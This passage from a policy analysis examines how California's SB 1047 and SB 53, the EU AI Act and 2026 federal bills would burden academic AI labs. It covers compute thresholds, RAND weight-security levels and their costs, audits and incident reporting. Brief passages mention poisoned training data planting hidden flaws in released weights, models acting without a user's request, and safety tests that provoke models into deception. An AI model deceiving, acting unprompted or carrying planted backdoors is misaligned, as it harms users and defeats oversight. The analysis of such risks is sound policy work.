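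(In March 2024 there was no publicly known model of that size to compare with. A university would have had to estimate how well its own unfinished model would perform and how well a hypothetical larger one would have performed.)

Under the March version, the university would have had to make this estimate before training. At that point, the developer of a covered model had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If so, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury; otherwise, it had to put in place safeguards such as cybersecurity protections and a shutdown capability. A research group that misjudged its future benchmark scores could therefore have unknowingly missed a required sworn filing.

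### Why compute thresholds are under pressure

Progress that makes strong models cheaper for universities also makes them cheaper for companies. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from social media that the total includes the later stages of training, which matters because California counts those stages too.

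On these figures, some of the most capable models are not frontier models under SB 53, though one commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models being above the threshold. The law still covers a company that has trained at least one larger model. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, and a smaller model wouldn't trigger it, however capable.

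Legislators could respond by lowering the threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), a draft federal bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026 and would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the complaint on November 30, saying that leading models use around 10^27 operations and that a threshold a hundred times lower would burden smaller developers. Kaplan's figures indicate that some leading models are much smaller than Sacks suggests, but they don't weaken his claim about the burden on smaller developers.

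Sacks was talking about startups, but the objection applies at least as well to public research. Ai2's national project could pay for a run of 10^25 operations with less than a tenth of its budget, and Apertus 1.5 has already reached about 71% of that number. A threshold of 10^25 would probably cover an academic or nonprofit model within a few years, even without the new investment Li had in mind.

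A compute threshold could also cover the wrong academic models, because it measures the operations used in training rather than how capable the model is. A consortium that trains on trillions of tokens of Romansh, Swiss German and a thousand other languages uses as many operations as a company that trains on the same number of tokens of code and chemistry. If the consortium's methods are also a year or two old, its model could pass 10^25 operations and still be much weaker than a company's model below the threshold.

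A capability test would leave that consortium alone and cover a different kind of academic group, one that is efficient. The obvious candidate is a lab that starts from a strong open-weight model or trains on its output, and gets excellent results for a few million dollars. How many such labs the test would cover depends on whether the legislature fixes the required performance or lets it rise with the best models:

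| Test | Can a lab tell before training? | Academic groups likely to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | None, unless a funder pays for a flagship model |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Large public consortia, even if their models are weak |
| Performance of a fixed older model | Only by forecasting | More of them every year |
| Performance close to the best current models | Only by forecasting, and competitors can change the answer | Very few |

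Legislators can also limit a law to models that both took more than 10^25 operations to train and perform close to the best current models. Such a law would cover Anthropic's efficient models and leave out nearly all academic ones, but it would miss a very capable model trained with less compute.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, roughly how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on loss and promise not to pass them until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. He meant this as a voluntary way to slow the most advanced work, not as a test of which developers a law covers. But a legal threshold based on loss would have one attraction for universities, because researchers can forecast loss fairly well before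 a large training run. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One weakness for legal purposes is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A fixed level of loss would also get cheaper for universities to reach every year, as would the performance of a fixed older model.

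### California's yearly review

California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change SB 53's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The first report is due by January 1, 2027, and the duty has no end date, according to the state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The definitions are supposed to reflect technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards.

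According to the California Department of Technology's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department has to consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that are simpler to apply, that outsiders can check, and that let people know earlier whether the law will cover them.

Most of these criteria favor compute thresholds. A lab knows how many operations it plans to use, and the calculation takes a few minutes. The result of a performance test is harder to know in advance and takes longer to get. But outsiders can measure a released model's performance much more easily than they can find out how much compute its training used, especially when the weights are public. Anyone can estimate the operations used to train Apertus or Olmo, but companies usually keep the necessary figures private, and Kaplan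 says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

The reference to international standards could lead California to lower its threshold, because the EU already uses 10^25 operations. Of the likely changes, this would be the worst for academic groups, unless the legislature also raised the revenue at which duties begin.

In 2025, people mostly expected the law's scope to grow by accident. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep", since cheaper computing and continued investment would take more models over 10^26 operations, and described the yearly review as the answer. The department now also has the opposite problem, because capable models are falling below the threshold. The review could therefore recommend a definition that covers smaller developers, although it was meant partly to keep them out.

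The department can only recommend changes. Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments replaced that power with the yearly report to the legislature, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains. The later text of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation, starting by January 1, 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. That bill's fixed $100 million cost condition would have protected universities from most such changes. SB 53 has no cost condition, so universities' protection is that legislators would have to pass a new law to change the definition, in public and with time for universities to object.

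The definition may soon matter more. On November 18, 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose what they do, and binding standards would cost a covered university more. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list which companies the policies should apply to among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They also note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so other states might copy a new definition.

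### The federal bills of 2026

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no compute thresholds and no exemption for research institutions. That is weak evidence that the bills lack such an exemption, since a short article for a general audience could easily leave it out.

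The FRONTIER Act, which has the clearest history on small developers, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered only frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million. California and New York set no minimum revenue for their lower tier. ArcaMax reports that the draft's upper tier began at $500 million, as in those states, and that developers in it had to publish safety frameworks.

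A $50 million minimum would exempt some nonprofits. EleutherAI would be far below it. The example lab would be outside the law if it were a standalone nonprofit with $30 million in revenue, but it would be in the lower tier if it had to count its $150 million in donated computing. Ai2, which took in $206 million in 2024, would be in the lower tier if it trained a covered model. The example university, with $6 billion, would be in the upper tier. The minimum would therefore help the nonprofits least likely to train a frontier model, but not a small lab inside a rich university.

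Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill's requirements depended on the developer's size and included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said it focused on "the handful of companies" doing the most advanced work. That suggests universities weren't the target, but, as with SB 1047, the definition could still cover one. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe her version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

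Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement would probably affect academic groups most when they release open weights. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a regulator would have good reason to be slower and stricter with a university's open release than with a company's equally capable chatbot.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors announced it on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and it is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Depending on what counts as internal deployment, this could affect a university that trains a model only to study it. The American state laws mostly do not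 regulate such work, and the EU exempts it. The draft would also let the government limit the inputs a developer uses or how fast its capabilities grow. A limit on growth might be awkward for an academic group that trains a large model once every few years, because each new model could be much more capable than the last while still far behind those of the leading companies.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, giving universities some time to prepare or ask for an exemption. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a nonprofit not covered by a federal law because its revenue was under $50 million could still count as a frontier developer under California law.

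## What securing model weights would cost

SB 1047 would have required the example lab to protect its model against hackers, including foreign intelligence services, before training began. SB 53, California's current law, requires much less. The lab would have to publish its security practices and follow them if it belonged to a university with $6 billion in revenue, but not if it were a standalone nonprofit. Strong security could cost the lab several million dollars in either case, but most of that spending would be voluntary under the current law.

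### What the laws require

AGORA's copy of SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the model's risks, including those from advanced persistent threats. The bill defines these as attackers who use several methods, such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, typically to establish themselves in an organization's systems and extract information.

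This rule would have required a developer to take reasonable precautions, so a break-in by a spy agency would not by itself have violated it. A weaker model would have needed less protection, but the lab would have had to choose its precautions before training, when it could only guess how dangerous the model would be.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) addresses security in one required item of a large frontier developer's safety framework, which must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own people. The developer must follow what it writes, but the law sets no minimum security standard, and the developer may redact details that would help an attacker.

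The EU AI Act sets a vague standard. It requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure.

### RAND's security levels

None of these laws explains what counts as adequate or reasonable security for a model. The most widely used answer comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization, whose researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights (RAND, 2024). They described five security levels, each including everything in the levels below it.

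| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, sign-off by several people, constant attempts to break in as a test |
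| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret material |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second. Users would still get their answers, but a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy the weights, and somebody might notice in that time.

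The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. Some insisted that weights can't be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought limiting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable.

SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats suggests SL4, the level at which RAND's measures should stop most state hackers. A court might have accepted SL3 from a small lab, especially if the lab's model was well behind the best ones. A court could hardly have demanded SL5, because RAND considered that level impossible to achieve in 2024.

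A nonprofit task force is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, or 33 times what the example lab spends in a year. The developer would train its models on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in a further enclosure within it, where only tested and signed code could run. The draft is for companies close to automating their own research, and no university is in that position. Even those companies can't yet buy everything they would need, because current AI chips lack some of the required security features. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), securing hardware supply chains and facilities would also take years.

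### Why universities start from a different place

Universities have some experience with rules like these because the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) imposes them on contractors. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal security standard, and the department checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC Level 2 covers that standard, and Level 3 adds protections against more capable attackers. RAND includes both the standard and CMMC Level 3 in its SL3 measures, so the contractor rules are a reasonable guide to what SL3 would involve on a campus.

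In August 2026, a coalition of research computing centers at 112 universities and national laboratories sent the department a list of complaints in *Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC) Response to Department of War* (Kelley, 2026). The main technical complaint is that the standard assumes an office full of desktop computers, whereas university researchers share large computing clusters. To comply, some members had moved their regulated projects into isolated virtual machines. A researcher working in one can't connect to the shared cluster or a collaborator's system in the same session, so a single job turns into several.

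The rules can also cover login and monitoring systems that a regulated project shares with the rest of the campus, so universities build duplicates. Kathryn Kelley, the coalition's director, argues that a duplicate login system may be less secure, because a system with few users gets less attention than the central one.

Managing people is probably harder than securing machines. Professors run their own projects, and many universities leave computing decisions to individual schools. The coalition concluded in an earlier paper (CASC 2025) that compliance often takes a "culture shift" among faculty and staff. Labs that rely on students also have to vet and train new people every year, and remove their access when they leave. Many AI researchers come from abroad, and an American university may struggle to check their backgrounds there. Excluding them by nationality would raise legal problems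 and deprive the lab of much of its talent.

The coalition was lobbying for lighter rules, so its account is likely to stress the difficulties. Some universities have met federal security rules, at least in part. UC San Diego obtained CMMC Level 2 certification for its regulated research program in the fall of 2025 and planned to add a shared high-performance cluster to it that December. UW–Madison assessed a sample of its federally funded research environments against more basic federal rules and found 88% compliance. Neither result gets a university to SL3, but a lab on either campus could build on existing security work.

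A lab can secure a model's weights while its researchers publish how they trained it, and neither California text forbids that. But publishing the method may help a rival or an attacker build something similar. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers how to protect this know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories and can leak in a short conversation. Protecting it would conflict with academic openness far more than protecting weights does.

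### What universities and contractors pay

Nobody appears to have published the cost of securing a frontier model at a university. The best substitutes are the Defense Department's estimates for CMMC, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out:

| Cost per organization | Small | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3 protections, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
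| Level 3 protections, yearly | $490,000 | $4.12 million |
| Level 3 assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

The Level 3 protection figures are government specialists' estimates, not contractors' actual bills. The Level 2 figures cover only the assessment, because the Defense Department assumed that contractors had already put the protections in place. That assumption could be badly wrong for an academic lab. The federal Small Business Administration puts the cost of outside certification at up to about $593,800 per small firm, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2026). In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the outside assessments at Levels 2 and 3 while it reviews the program, but contractors must still meet the underlying standard.

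Universities' own figures are incomplete. The University of Miami's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* page lists charges of $100,000 and $50,000 for a project at CMMC Level 2, but no price for Level 3. Computing inside Miami's secure enclave starts at $700 a year for four processor cores and one terabyte of storage. A lab could perhaps store its weights there but could not train them. UT Austin, which is planning a secure enclave for the whole university, still needed to hire 10 to 13 technical and compliance staff. At the Defense Department's rate of about $82 an hour for a senior IT specialist, each would cost around $170,000 a year, for an annual total of $1.7 million to $2.2 million.

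The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, surveyed its members about the cost of federal research security rules, which concern disclosures by researchers, such as their other sources of funding. It projected average first-year costs of over $100,000 even at smaller institutions. Those figures should be left out of an estimate for securing model weights because they don't cover cybersecurity. Lynch explains in *COGR report on research security and the costs of compliance* that the association left that subject for a later phase of the survey.

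### An estimate for the example lab

A standalone nonprofit with a $30 million budget resembles the Defense Department's small contractor, and so may a university lab that can separate its staff, logins and machines from the rest of the campus. If it can't, the larger contractor is a better comparison. The estimate below is for roughly SL3. It assumes the separate lab hires five people, about the minimum for having somebody on duty at all hours, and the university hires a team the size of the one Austin wanted.

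| Cost | Separate lab | Lab tied into university systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching CMMC Level 2, one-off | Up to $0.6 million | Assumed already done |
| Adding Level 3 protections, one-off | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| **Total one-off** | **Up to $3.3 million** | **$21.1 million** |
| Upkeep, yearly | $0.5 million | $4.1 million |
| Assessments, yearly average | $0.04 million | $0.05 million |
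| New staff, yearly | $0.9 million | $1.7–2.2 million |
| **Total yearly** | **$1.4 million** | **$5.9–6.4 million** |

Spread over three years, the cost to the separate lab would be about $2.5 million a year, or 8% of its budget. Securing the lab tied into university systems would cost about $13 million a year, more than 40% of the lab's budget but only 0.2% of the university's revenue. The burden on that lab therefore depends heavily on whether the university pays for security centrally or charges the lab.

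These totals could easily be off by a factor of two. The department's upkeep figures may already include some of the new staff, so the separate lab's yearly cost could fall to around $0.5 million. The totals could also be too low, because a contractor protecting documents doesn't need to secure thousands of AI chips. The example lab uses donated computing, so the donor might provide guarded buildings and secure hardware. If the donor offered an ordinary research cluster instead, the lab would have to pay for changes or accept less protection.

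Most of these costs are fixed. A lab needs about the same login system and security team whether it trains one model or three, and doubling the size of a model doesn't double the number of people to vet. This favors large developers, which can spread the expense over more work.

The cost of delays and slower computing does grow with the size of the model. If the example lab finishes its $150 million run in three months, it uses about $1.6 million of computing a day. Leaving the chips idle for one day while somebody reviews suspicious code would waste more than the separate lab spends on security in a year. If encryption and monitoring slowed the run by 2% (an invented figure), the loss would be $3 million, nearly as much as the whole one-off cost. For a run twice as large, it would be $6 million. Even if the donor paid for the chips, the lab would get less training out of them.

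The legal minimum under SB 53 is far cheaper. If a director spends two weeks on the university's written security practices and two senior IT specialists spend four weeks each, the work costs about $41,000 at the Defense Department's hourly rates. A university with decent security could describe what it already does, but the description would be public, and weak practices might alarm its funders. Under SB 1047, a description would not have been enough, because the lab's protections would have had to be reasonable for the risk.

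### Monitoring and faculty autonomy

Some security measures also reduce professors' control over their own computers, as happened when the University of California required Trellix, a program for endpoint detection and response. Such software runs on each computer, watches for signs of an attack and can respond to them. The Daily Bruin (2025), UCLA's student newspaper, reported that the requirement dates from a February 2024 letter by Michael Drake, then the university's president.

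Faculty objected over the following year. In May 2025, Barish sent Riverside's leaders a letter on behalf of the campus senate's executive council, *Request for a freeze on the rollout of the new cybersecurity software* (2025). The council called other security measures, training and multifactor login, "relatively uncontroversial". On June 12, the systemwide faculty assembly voted 27 to 6, with 14 abstentions, to ask the university to stop using Trellix. The UC Academic Senate's *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software* (2025) objected that the program could upload or alter files without the user's consent, and that the government might gain access to academic data.

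In its July reply, the administration refused to stop, citing increasingly frequent and sophisticated attacks on faculty accounts and research (University of California, 2025). It added that more than 600 colleges and universities had the same software. In October the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2025) joined the dispute, arguing that the policy violated academic freedom and shared governance, the principle that faculty help to run the university.

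Drake's successor, James Milliken, told the assembly that month that the university had to balance privacy with security risk, according to the faculty computing committee's minutes (UCACC, *Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The committee's December minutes (UCACC, *Meeting Minutes*, 2025) mention a recent attack that security measures had apparently uncovered, which gave the administration some support. By April 2026 the university was finishing contracts with new security vendors and had negotiated assurances about privacy (UCACC, 2026).

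The example lab could avoid most of this dispute. The university wanted the software on employees' computers across every campus, while a lab protecting one model could monitor a few dozen people on dedicated machines without putting the software on anyone's laptop. Researchers could decide whether working on the project was worth being monitored. The vote was also closer than it looks, since 20 of the 47 members opposed the resolution or abstained.

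A narrower system would still restrict research. At SL3, people work with the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. They can still ask the model questions, but a doctoral student who wants to trace how the model reaches its answers may need to read the weights directly and run unusual code on them. Each new experiment might need a security review. A company can make these reviews a condition of employment, but a university that required them would limit what its own students and professors can study.

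### The falling price of an attack

RAND's levels rank attackers by skill and resources, and AI is making skill easier to acquire. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures the models' hacking skill partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks.

A model breaking into a cyber range doesn't have to bribe an employee or get past a guard, so a real theft can be harder. But if amateurs can rent the abilities of a professional team, SL1 and SL2 will stop fewer of the people they were meant to stop, and labs that rely on being too obscure to interest skilled hackers will be more at risk.

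Defenders can use AI models too. RAND's SL3 calls for a well-funded outside team to keep trying to break in, one of the measures a small lab would find hardest to afford. A lab with access to a capable model could run many of those tests itself, then spend its money on fixing the flaws they reveal. Whether this makes security cheaper overall depends on how quickly the lab can make repairs, and universities with old systems and small IT teams are often slow to make them.

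### Weights that the lab plans to publish

The example lab plans to let anyone download its model, so it is unclear why it should first pay millions of dollars to keep the weights secret. RAND sees no value in securing individual copies once a model is public. SB 53 covers only unreleased weights, and SB 1047 covered only copies the developer controlled. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers protect a model's weights against theft only until they publish them.

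Before publication, keeping a model's weights secret mainly lets the lab reconsider releasing them. Testing might show that the finished model gives useful help with biological weapons. The lab could then withhold the model or retrain it without the dangerous material, but neither would do much good if a thief already had the original. If the lab would withhold only one model in 20, secrecy merely delays access to the other 19. But the lab can't know before testing which model will be dangerous, and it can't recover a stolen copy afterward.

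The value of SL3 security depends on which other models people can download. If stronger open-weight models with the same dangerous abilities are already available, a thief gains almost nothing by stealing the lab's model. Ordinary good security would then be enough, and most of the $3.3 million would be better spent elsewhere. The case for SL3 is much stronger if the lab expects its model to be the most capable open-weight model in the world. SB 1047 left room for this distinction by requiring protections to match the risk, but the lab would have had to forecast how its model would compare with others before training it.

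Secrecy can also give others time to prepare. A lab might share its model privately with security researchers for a month so that they can fix the software flaws it finds before criminals can use the model. If criminals stole it at the start of that month, they would have it as early as the researchers. A lab that publishes copies of its weights during training has much less to protect, at least until the model becomes capable enough to worry about.

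Publication makes tampering worse, because an intruder who changed the training data or the weights could plant a hidden flaw that the lab would then pass on to everyone who downloaded the model. One cheap protection is to publish a digital fingerprint of the correct files, so that users can check that nobody has swapped them. But users can't tell from a fingerprint whether somebody poisoned the data before training, and Thiergart and colleagues describe reliable detection of poisoned data as an unsolved research problem.

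## What testing, audits and reporting would cost

SB 1047 would have required the example lab to write a safety plan, test its model, hire an auditor every year, file a signed statement, report incidents and inform its staff. On the estimates below, this would have cost $1.1 million to $1.2 million in the first year and roughly $350,000 to $460,000 in each later year. That is less than strong security would cost, and a lab spending $30 million a year could probably afford it. But SB 1047 set no clear end to the yearly costs. SB 53 requires far less, perhaps a hundred hours of work if the lab is a standalone nonprofit.

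### The written protocol

Before training, the lab would have had to write a safety and security protocol. The bill's text in AGORA lists nine things the protocol had to cover, including how the lab would test the model, when it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol later. An outsider had to be able to tell from the protocol whether the lab was following it. The lab would also have had to publish a redacted copy, send it to the Attorney General, and review the protocol every year.

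The bill also required the lab to put senior people in charge of making everyone comply. This is ordinary management in a company, but a professor can instruct only the lab's own employees. A colleague from another department who works on the same model has a different boss or, with tenure, little supervision. The university could have enforced compliance best by controlling access to the model, because under the bill, protocols were expected to make compliance a condition of training, operating or possessing it.

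### Tests that others can repeat

The lab had to assess the model for critical harms, and record the tests so that others could repeat them, before anyone used the model for anything other than its training or evaluation. If the chemistry department wanted to try the unreleased model in its research, it would have had to wait for the lab to finish the assessment.

Academics are used to documenting experiments so that others can repeat them, and an open release makes repeating them easier because anyone can download the same model. Records of tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. A complete record of a biological weapons test, for example, contains the questions and the model's best answers, which a university shouldn't put in a public repository. The bill required the lab to keep these records but not to publish them, so the lab would have needed a secure archive and rules about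 who could read it.

The protocol also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. People can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, so the lab would have learned little from testing only the released version. It would have had to try to remove the model's refusals itself before running the tests.

### The yearly audit

From January 2026, the lab would have paid an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, including its internal controls, and published a redacted version of the auditor's report. The state agency in charge had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for these audits, so the first auditors might have had little guidance beyond "best practices for auditors", in a field where few audits had been done.

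Most research universities already pay for a yearly audit of their federal grants. The accounting firms that do these audits could check whether the lab reviewed its protocol on time, but they couldn't judge whether its nerve agent test was any good. Many of the people who could are academics, and some will have trained with the lab's staff or hope to work with them. A private university might have struggled to find an auditor who was both competent and independent.

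*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, warns that small startups that can't manage even the least demanding audits might give up on launching products. It defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. An audit requirement limited to these systems would exclude many academic models, even ones that used a lot of computing power.

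### Who signs for a university

The lab had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year after that. The signer had to be "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The statement had to include an assessment of the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol was inadequate. It also had to describe how the signer had checked compliance and which materials they had reviewed.

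At a standalone nonprofit, the chief executive could sign after a few meetings with the team. A university's chief technology officer, if it has one, typically runs campus systems and may never have met the lab's staff. The vice president for research is a more natural choice, since that office usually handles the university's promises to federal funders. But a vice president who oversees thousands of projects would have to rely on what the lab says about its own work, and would reasonably want legal advice and an internal review before signing.

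### Incidents, students and staff notices

The lab would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included theft or accidental release of the weights, a critical failure of the lab's controls, and the model acting without a user's request. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. Doctoral students would have needed to know whom to call about a possible incident, even outside working hours.

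Safety researchers often deliberately provoke models into misbehaving. SB 1047's incident reporting rule had no exception for these experiments. A careful experiment on an isolated machine probably wouldn't have increased the risk of a critical harm, but someone at the lab would have had three days to decide whether it had. SB 53 doesn't require labs to report deception during a test designed to elicit it.

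The bill also protected employees who reported problems to the state. The lab had to tell everyone working on the model about these rights and give them an anonymous way to complain internally. It had to send a monthly update to each person who complained and keep the complaints and its responses for at least seven years.

It is unclear whether students counted as employees under the bill. It borrowed its definition from California's Labor Code and added contractors, corporate officers, and unpaid advisors who work on critical risks, so a visiting professor who gave free advice about biological risks would have been protected. A doctoral student on a research salary would probably have qualified too. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2016 that student assistants at Columbia were employees, although that was under federal law. Students on fellowships and undergraduates who ran tests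 for course credit are harder to classify and might not have been protected.

The lab could have avoided most of the confusion by sending the notice to everyone, at almost no extra cost. The definition would have mattered more to a student who reported a problem and then got a bad reference from an adviser.

### Duties with no clear end

The lab had to keep its protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model "is made available" for public use, plus five years. For a chatbot, the five years begin when the company switches it off. For downloadable weights, the start date depends on who has to be making the model available. If the bill meant only the developer, the five years would begin when the lab took down its download page, but if a copy on somebody else's server also counted, that period might never begin.

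Storage is cheap. The University of Miami charges $700 a year for a terabyte in its secure enclave, so fifty years would cost $35,000 at that price. It would be harder to make sure that somebody in the 2070s still knew what the files were, long after the grant had ended and the students had left.

The yearly duties are a bigger problem for a lab that depends on grants. The bill set no end date for the audits, and it required the signed statement for as long as the model remained available. If the recurring work cost $350,000 to $460,000 a year indefinitely, paying for it would take an endowment of about $9 million to $12 million, earning 4% above inflation. The endowment needed for one model would equal roughly a third of the example lab's yearly budget.

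A fixed period after which reporting ends would have solved this. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies developing powerful models report to it every quarter. A company that no longer met the criteria would have been able to stop after seven consecutive reports with nothing new in them, or a little under two years (Federal Register, 2024).

### What SB 53 requires instead

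Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the $500 million revenue threshold only has to publish a short transparency report with each new model. According to AGORA's copy of the law, developers can put the report's seven items in a model card, the fact sheet that normally accompanies a released model. Most academic groups write model cards anyway. New York also requires a transparency report from every frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so one document may well serve for both states.

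A lab has 15 days to report an incident in California, or 24 hours if somebody's life is at risk. It can amend the report after the deadline, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation by then. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, a lab whose model is available there will have to report within 72 hours, even when California allows 15 days.

SB 1047's incident rule covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, but SB 53's rule covers incidents "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models. If the example lab learned five years after release that a downloaded copy had helped to kill people, it would probably have to report this, though the law doesn't require it to look for such cases.

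SB 53's staff notices go only to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, perhaps three people at the example lab. If the lab belongs to a university with $6 billion in revenue, it must also give them an anonymous way to complain, though a complaint from such a small group would be hard to keep anonymous. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's legislature removed similar protections from its own law.

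The university's safety framework must also cover ten topics, such as how the university decides that a model is too dangerous to release and whether it uses outside testers. The university must report to the state on internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A university that does very little testing could apparently comply by saying so publicly.

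### Why California dropped the 2030 audit

SB 53 nearly included an audit requirement too. In July 2025, the bill's author agreed to amendments requiring yearly independent audits from 2030. The committee argued in its July analysis that developers shouldn't assess themselves without outside checks. It acknowledged complaints that there were few qualified auditors, no agreed standards, and practical barriers to model access. The 2030 start was meant to give the audit market time to grow.

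By September the bill no longer required an audit. The committee cited opponents' concerns, as it had for the higher revenue threshold, but didn't say who had objected to the audit or whether cost was the issue. The change looks like a political concession, since the delay had already addressed the complaint that auditors weren't ready. There is no sign that the cost to universities played a part. The University of California was listed among the bill's supporters in September, although it also stood to host CalCompute.

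The example lab's open release would replace part of an audit, because outsiders could download the model and check the lab's test results more thoroughly than they could for a company's private model. They still couldn't see whether the lab had followed its own procedures before the release.

### Documented hours and prices

Nobody appears to publish a standard price for auditing a frontier developer or for a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with weapons, hacking and similar harms. Existing cost figures mostly cover paperwork.

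The best official estimate comes from the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which put the work at 5,000 hours a year in total for about 15 companies, according to CCIA (2024), a technology trade group. That is 333 hours each, or about $27,000 at the $82 an hour that the Defense Department assumes for a senior IT specialist. The reports would have included the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harmful things, but the hours were for the survey, and presumably not for the red-teaming itself. Some of the 15 companies may have had only computing clusters to report, so the average could understate the work for a model developer. CCIA thought quarterly reports were too frequent and asked for one or two a year.

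Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, thinks official estimates of this kind are too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (2025), Rinehart had three chatbots act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with the Commerce proposal and California's privacy rules. Their cost estimates were consistently higher than the official ones. Rinehart later used a similar method on New York's RAISE Act in AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic*.

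The gap may mean that officials underestimate the work, or that chatbots overestimate it. Nobody has compared either set of estimates with a real developer's timesheets. Agreement among chatbots is weak evidence that their estimates are right, because they were trained on similar text.

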